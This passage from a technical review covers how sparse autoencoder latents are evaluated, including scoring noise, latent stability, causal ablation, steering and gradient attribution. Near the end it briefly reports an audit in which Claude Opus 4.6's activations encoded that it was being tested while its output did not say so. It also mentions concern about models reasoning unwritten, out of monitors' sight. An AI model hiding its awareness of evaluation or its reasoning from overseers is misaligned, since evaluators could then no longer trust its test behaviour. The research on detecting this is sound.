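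For latent 2208, five draws led to nearly identical explanations, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore attribute the noise to the passages used for scoring.

Across the five draws for Pythia, average detection scores ranged only from 0.61 to 0.63, which is consistent with Chanin's small standard deviation, since SAEBench also uses detection. Average simulation scores varied far more, from −0.12 to 0.52. If each latent's score varied independently, an average over more than 200 latents would have a standard error of only about 0.02, so something must have raised or lowered the scores of many latents at once. Comparing simulation scores from different papers is therefore risky. Scoring two SAEs on the same texts with the same procedure should remove much of this problem.

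For single latents, even detection was unreliable. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between latents}}{\text{variance between latents} + \text{variance within each latent's scores}}$$

Repeatability is 1 if every latent gets the same score each time, and about 0 if the differences between latents are all noise. For detection scores, it was 0.75 and 0.85 in the two models when only the explainer changed, but 0.18 and 0.07 when the draw changed.

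The short tests probably explain part of this, since each latent's detection score used ten activating and ten random passages. If a judge is right on 65% of passages, chance can give the score a standard deviation of up to 0.11. With 100 passages of each kind, as in the study by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, the standard deviation would be at most 0.03.

Van der Ben and colleagues also advise against relying on fuzzing alone, because its scores changed when they reworded the explanation. But their average fuzzing scores for Pythia were only 0.53 to 0.57, while Paulo, Mallen and colleagues reported a median of 0.76 for another model. If nearly every latent scores close to chance, a repeated test has few real differences to reproduce. The problem may be their version of fuzzing rather than the method itself.

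They recommend that researchers repeat the scoring with several draws, report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), and state which texts, examples and explainer they used. Repeating the draws takes little compute, and it matters most to anyone who plans to pick the ten best latents.

### Latents that appear in only one run

Retraining an SAE also changes its latents. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents. They paired the latents one to one, choosing the pairing with the greatest overall similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner.

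The share was 42% for a smaller SAE on Pythia 160M, and it was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK ones. Training more SAEs produced matches for more latents, but only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no match in the other eight.

An unstable latent can still be interpretable. One of the Pythia SAEs had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in another SAE pointed in an almost unrelated direction (a similarity of 0.10) and responded to characters inside longer words. A reader who knows the first latent's explanation can still predict when it activates, even though the second SAE has no close match for it. But Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its high score, and latents that recurred in more SAEs scored better on average.

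Instability does weaken the claims that the latent is a natural unit of the network and that an SAE gives a complete list of the network's features. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would have found no latent for these citations, but that would have been poor evidence that the network doesn't represent them.

Stable and unstable latents also tend to differ in kind. Gerasimov and colleagues compared latents that reappeared in at least 95% of their GPT-2 runs with latents that reappeared in at most 5%. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their explanations alone with an accuracy of 0.88.

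Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing stable latents damaged the SAE's reconstruction much more than removing unstable ones. Unstable latents activated less than half as often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair.

Keeping only stable latents can discard meaningful ones, as it did with the zinc latents in the protein study. Still, when Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the most reproducible latents of many runs and trained them briefly, these explained nearly as much variance as ordinary SAEs.

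### Matching latents to concepts people have labelled

Some image collections provide a partial set of known answers, because people have labelled what each picture contains. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used two such collections, one of bird photographs with labels for 312 attributes, such as a striped belly, and one of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2.

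For each label, they looked for latents that activate on the images with that label and on no others. One latent may cover only part of a concept, so they allowed groups of up to three:

1. Pick the latent that best fits the label.
2. Set aside the images it already covers, and pick the latent that best fits the rest.
3. Stop when another latent no longer improves the F1 score, or when the group has three.

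Suppose ten birds have striped bellies. One latent activates on six of them and on no other birds, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.75. A second latent activates on the other four and on one bird with a plain belly. Together they have an F1 of 0.95.

A larger dictionary will produce more matches by chance, as Korznikov and colleagues suggested for probing. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

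A latent can also match a label only because two attributes often appear together in the photographs. If most striped birds in the collection stand on branches, a latent for branches would match the label "striped belly". To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. For the birds, they replaced one attribute with another, such as a solid breast with a spotted one. For the scenes, they removed an object. After checking the results, they kept 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs.

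The test then checks whether the matched latents respond. If the latents for "spotted" switch on in 50% of pairs and those for "solid" switch off in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. A latent for branches would contribute nothing, because the branch is the same in both pictures. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero. An existing measure, which scores latents by how similar their top images are, barely distinguished the two from trained SAEs.

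Larger dictionaries sometimes did worse on the edited pictures. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of the birds, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On the scenes, as the dictionary grew, the response to edits eventually declined in three of the four SAE designs, but the match with the labels did not. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate sizes are the most interpretable.

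Part of this decline may come from the labels. A larger dictionary can split "striped belly" into many narrow latents, perhaps one for each species. Each could be easy to understand, but a group of three would cover only some of the striped birds. An edited picture may also show a combination of features that no real species has, so a species-specific latent would not activate. Some edits were also flawed. The researchers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that their automatic filter had accepted and rejected about 11%.

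The more basic limit is that this method counts only concepts that people have already listed. The labels for the birds describe colours, shapes and patterns. A latent for birds photographed through a window would match none of them, even if every reader could recognize it. The score averages over labels, so this latent would not directly affect it. But an SAE with many such latents has fewer left for the listed concepts, and could score lower than an SAE that has learned less about the pictures.

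Klotz and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest having vision-language models write the lists of concepts. Longer lists would help, but a person or model would still have to think of each concept in advance, and researchers use SAEs largely to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Labels are therefore better for checking whether an SAE has found a known concept than for judging the rest of its dictionary.

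## Whether an interpretable feature matters to the model

People can recognize a latent's pattern and predict when it activates even if no later layer uses that latent. To find out whether the network uses a feature, researchers change the feature and measure how the output changes.

### Changing a feature and measuring the output

Let **h** be the network's activation vector at one token, **d** the decoder direction of a latent, and *a* the latent's activation there. Researchers use three basic interventions:

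- Removing the latent, or ablation: replace **h** with **h** − *a***d**.
- Adding to it, or steering: replace **h** with **h** + *c***d**, where the researcher chooses the strength *c*.
- Swapping it, or interchange: replace **h** with **h** + (*a*′ − *a*)**d**, where *a*′ is the latent's activation on a different input.

The later layers then run as usual. The researcher compares the new output with the original one, often through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities:

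$$D = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{p'_t}$$

Here *p*<sub>t</sub> is the probability of token *t* before the change and *p*′<sub>t</sub> is its probability afterwards. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before the change and 0.5 each afterwards, *D* is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 ≈ 0.37. If the probabilities don't change, *D* is 0.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal research notes, describes a language model that outputs "Green" when prompted for the colour of grass. Two of the features active on this prompt look almost the same. Both are in the middle layers, fire on the word "green" and in text about the colour, and directly promote green-related words. Suppressing one of them changes the output to "Red", but suppressing the other has no effect.

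The researchers then checked which later features the two features each influence. The one that had no effect earlier connects mainly to features for hex codes, which represent colours as numbers in computer code. So they asked the model for the hex value of green, and suppressing that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). A feature that makes no difference on one prompt may therefore still matter on another.

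They also tested whether a language model could identify which of several similar-looking features changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in ten groups of three to five, each containing only one that changed the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature most. Also showing it the later features that each one influences improved the score to 0.381. Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers had chosen features that were hard to tell apart, so the gap will usually be smaller for ordinary features.

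### A test of neuron explanations in 2023

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues applied both kinds of test to GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Only 64% of the texts that fitted an explanation activated its neuron, and only 50% of the texts that activated a neuron fitted its explanation. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

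For the causal test, Huang and colleagues used tasks that depend on a particular concept. For example, given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If a neuron carries the year, then replacing its value with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Since many neurons might carry a concept together, the researchers replaced the values of whole groups of neurons with similar explanations, such as all those about numbers or places.

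On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, though neurons for numbers had more. The test could detect causal effects, because neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the concept in the test sentences had much larger effects on every task. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. The activations therefore contained information about which neurons mattered, but the written explanations lost most of it.

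These results concern neurons and explanations from 2023, and later methods may do better. Huang and colleagues also found no task where changing a single neuron changed the model's answer as predicted, so single neurons may have been the wrong units to explain.

### Describing what a feature makes the model say

Most explanations summarize the texts that activate a feature, but someone who wants to steer a model needs to know what the feature does to the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways of finding out:

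- VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token. The highest and lowest scores show which tokens the feature promotes and suppresses.
- TokenChange sets the feature to a high value while the model reads 32 random passages, and records which tokens' scores change most.

A language model then writes a description from the list of tokens. For example, one feature activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Neither fact describes the feature well alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

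To test a description against a feature's effect on output, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had the model continue prompts such as "I think" while they held the feature at a high value. They did the same with two random features. A judge then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time. For SAE latents on the main activations of Gemma 2 2B, descriptions based on activating texts passed this output test 49% of the time and VocabProj descriptions passed 57% of the time, but the descriptions based on activating texts were better at predicting what activates a feature. Combining the two kinds gave the best results on both tests, with more than 60% passing the output test.

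The two kinds of description often agree. The researchers compared the two for 100 latents whose descriptions had passed both tests, and judged 41% of the pairs to be similar. In 23%, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23% the output description was more general. In the remaining 13%, they had no clear connection.

Lists of tokens can't describe every feature. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured how often a latent's most promoted tokens form a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Only about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models passed this test, though the exact share depends on the threshold. A sample of latents that passed did have the expected effect. Liu and Deng removed 100 such latents, one at a time, from each of several layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B,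 and measured the change in the score of each latent's most promoted token. In 88–100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, this change was larger than when they removed a latent of similar strength that had failed the test. The latents that failed may still do something important that a list of tokens would not show, such as directing the model's attention to another word.

### Interpretable dictionaries and steering

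If interpretable latents are also the ones that matter, SAEs with higher interpretability scores should be better for steering. In October 2025, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested this with 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, the researchers steered the model with 100 latents, and a language model rated the resulting texts from 0 to 2 on whether they expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the score zero.

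Kendall's τ between interpretability and steering was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. This means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time, excluding ties. Some of this relationship may come from sparsity, which can affect both scores. Among SAEs of similar sparsity, the average τ fell to 0.165, and its confidence interval included zero.

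They then looked for the latents that steer best by amplifying each one and measuring how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed. Steering with the latents that produced large changes raised the average score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, which is still low on a scale that goes up to 2. The gains on the other two models were similar.

After this selection, τ was −0.069, which is not significantly different from zero. The paper concludes that interpretability and usefulness diverge even more among the best latents for steering. But this τ measures how interpretability correlates with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering score after selection. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The second SAE is better both before and after selection, but its gain is 100%, compared with 200% for the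 first. The result therefore shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection, but more interpretable SAEs may still steer better afterward.

The study also compares averages over whole SAEs, so it leaves open whether the more interpretable latents within one SAE are better for steering.

### Finding the latents behind a behaviour

Researchers often look for the latents behind a behaviour by ranking them by how closely their activations track it. Guo and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether such rankings predict the effect of intervening on the latents. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that a statistical method ranked first hardly changes this probability, but removing the latent ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403, even though that removal changes the activations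 much less. They chose this example afterwards, using a rule that required a contrast, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

A small example shows why the rankings can fail. Suppose two directions in a network always have the same value, and the output depends only on the second. Across ordinary prompts, the output rises by 1 whenever the first direction rises by 1, so a line fitted to the data has a slope of 1. But changing only the first direction has no effect on the output. Collecting more prompts would not reveal this, because the two directions never vary separately.

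The gradient can distinguish them. It measures how much the output would respond to a tiny change in each direction, which here is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. For a planned change **Δ** to the activations, the predicted effect on the output *F* is

$$\mathbf{\Delta}\cdot\nabla F$$

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared its predictions of ablation effects with those from fitted lines for single latents in four language models. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the fitted lines.

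The fitted lines scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The lines used only a latent's activation at the last token, while many of the latents activated earlier in the prompt. Lines fitted to averages over all tokens mostly avoided this problem but still tended to predict effects that were too large. The gradient assumes a small change, so its predictions were far off for most latents when the researchers steered with five times a latent's highest observed activation.

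### Choosing where to remove a latent

A latent may activate on hundreds of tokens, and removing it can have a different effect at each one. Researchers usually measure the effect at the token where the latent activates most strongly. But that token depends on the SAE, so researchers comparing two SAEs may measure the same latent at different tokens.

Suppose two SAEs each have a version of the same latent, and in both, removing it changes the output by 0.30 at one token and by 0.05 at another. If each version is measured at the token where it is strongest, and that is the first token in one SAE and the second in the other, the latent seems six times as important in the first SAE. Measuring both at the same token would remove the difference.

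*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, August 2026) measured how often a latent's strongest token stays the same when the SAE is trained with different settings. For each of two Gemma models, Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights but varied settings such as sparsity, so that each latent had a counterpart in the other five. Between two SAEs, only 13.9% of latents in one model and 11.3% in the other activated most strongly on the same token as their counterparts. The percentages fell further when Noël used more text, because there were more tokens to choose from.

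At each SAE's own strongest tokens, differences between SAEs on particular latents made up 7.6% of the variation in measured effects for one model and 11.9% for the other. At shared tokens, these figures fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. A different rule for choosing the shared tokens gave 6.3% instead of 2.4%, so the size of the improvement depends partly on the rule. The comparison also excludes latents that don't activate on the same token in all six SAEs, which are about half of those tested in one model and two thirds in the other.

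The effect of an ablation also depends on how much it changes the activations, and removing a strongly active latent changes them more than removing a weak one. Noël compared the rarest latents of a trained SAE with similarly rare ones from a dictionary with random directions. The trained SAE's latents had smaller effects on the output, but larger effects per unit of change to the activations. A paper that reports an ablation effect should therefore state which tokens it used and whether it adjusted for the size of the change.

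### Replacing activations with predictions from explanations

If explanations captured everything important about a layer's latents, a model should still work when predictions from those explanations replace the real activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on one layer of Pythia 160M. They used a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to predict a layer's output from its input. It had 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time. The experiment had four steps:

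1. A language model writes an explanation of each latent.
2. Llama 3 8B reads each explanation and a passage, and predicts how active the latent is on the last token.
3. A program adjusts the predictions so that each latent is active about as often, and as strongly, as it really is.
4. The transcoder's decoder turns the predictions into the layer's output, and the rest of Pythia runs as usual.

When activations predicted from the explanations replaced all the real ones, Pythia predicted the next token about as poorly as a version trained on only 10–15% of the data. Its performance was about the same when zeros replaced the transcoder's output, so using the explanations was hardly better than assuming that no latent was ever active. Results with an SAE were similar.

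Most of the problem came from false alarms, where Llama marked inactive latents as active. It correctly rejected about 80% of inactive latents, leaving roughly 6,500 false alarms on every token. Even at 99%, it would wrongly mark about 327 latents as active, ten times the number that really are. To have no more false alarms than real activations, it would need to reject about 99.9% of inactive latents. Adjusting the predictions removed many of the false alarms but also many correctly predicted activations.

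An accuracy of 80% on both active and inactive passages would be a respectable detection score but far too low for rebuilding a layer. The scores were still somewhat informative, because latents with higher scores had fewer false positives and fewer false negatives.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that explanations need more detail. But their experiment can't determine whether the explanations were bad or the predictor was too weak, and the predictor, Llama 3 8B, is a small model by current standards. Repeating the test with a stronger model would help, although 10,000 passages already required about 327 million predictions.

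### Usefulness and exploration

Some researchers conclude that an interpretation should be judged by its usefulness. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a similar position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress with experiments. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recommends proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for important safety problems. The PROXANN test for topic models also assesses usefulness, by checking whether people can use a topic to sort documents.

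The two "green" features are good evidence for this view, because reading their activating texts could not have shown which one produced the answer. But a usefulness test measures success at one task, and the feature that seemed useless for naming the colour of grass was important for hex codes. Such tests also need controls, because a partly random dictionary matched a trained SAE on one editing test.

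Investigators often don't know what to look for, and recognisable features can help them find it. Someone auditing a model for hidden behaviour can read thousands of feature descriptions, notice something unexpected, and then test it by intervention. Huang and colleagues accept, despite their negative results, that explanations can help people explore hypotheses, and Guo and colleagues say the same of discovery scores. Some applications don't require the model to use the feature causally. For example, a latent that reliably activates on harmful text can serve as a detector even if removing it leaves the model's output unchanged.

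*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) suggests that readable descriptions can lead researchers to useful features when the descriptions cover both inputs and outputs. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than keyword search.

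Researchers can now explore a model's activations without starting from a dictionary of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to translate an activation vector into text and another to rebuild the vector from that text. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the translations pointed to cases where the model's activations encoded that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods, because training rewards translations that allow accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true.

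In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that Anthropic's interpretability team is also giving more weight to research likely to help AI safety work within about 18 months. One reason is a concern that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activations.
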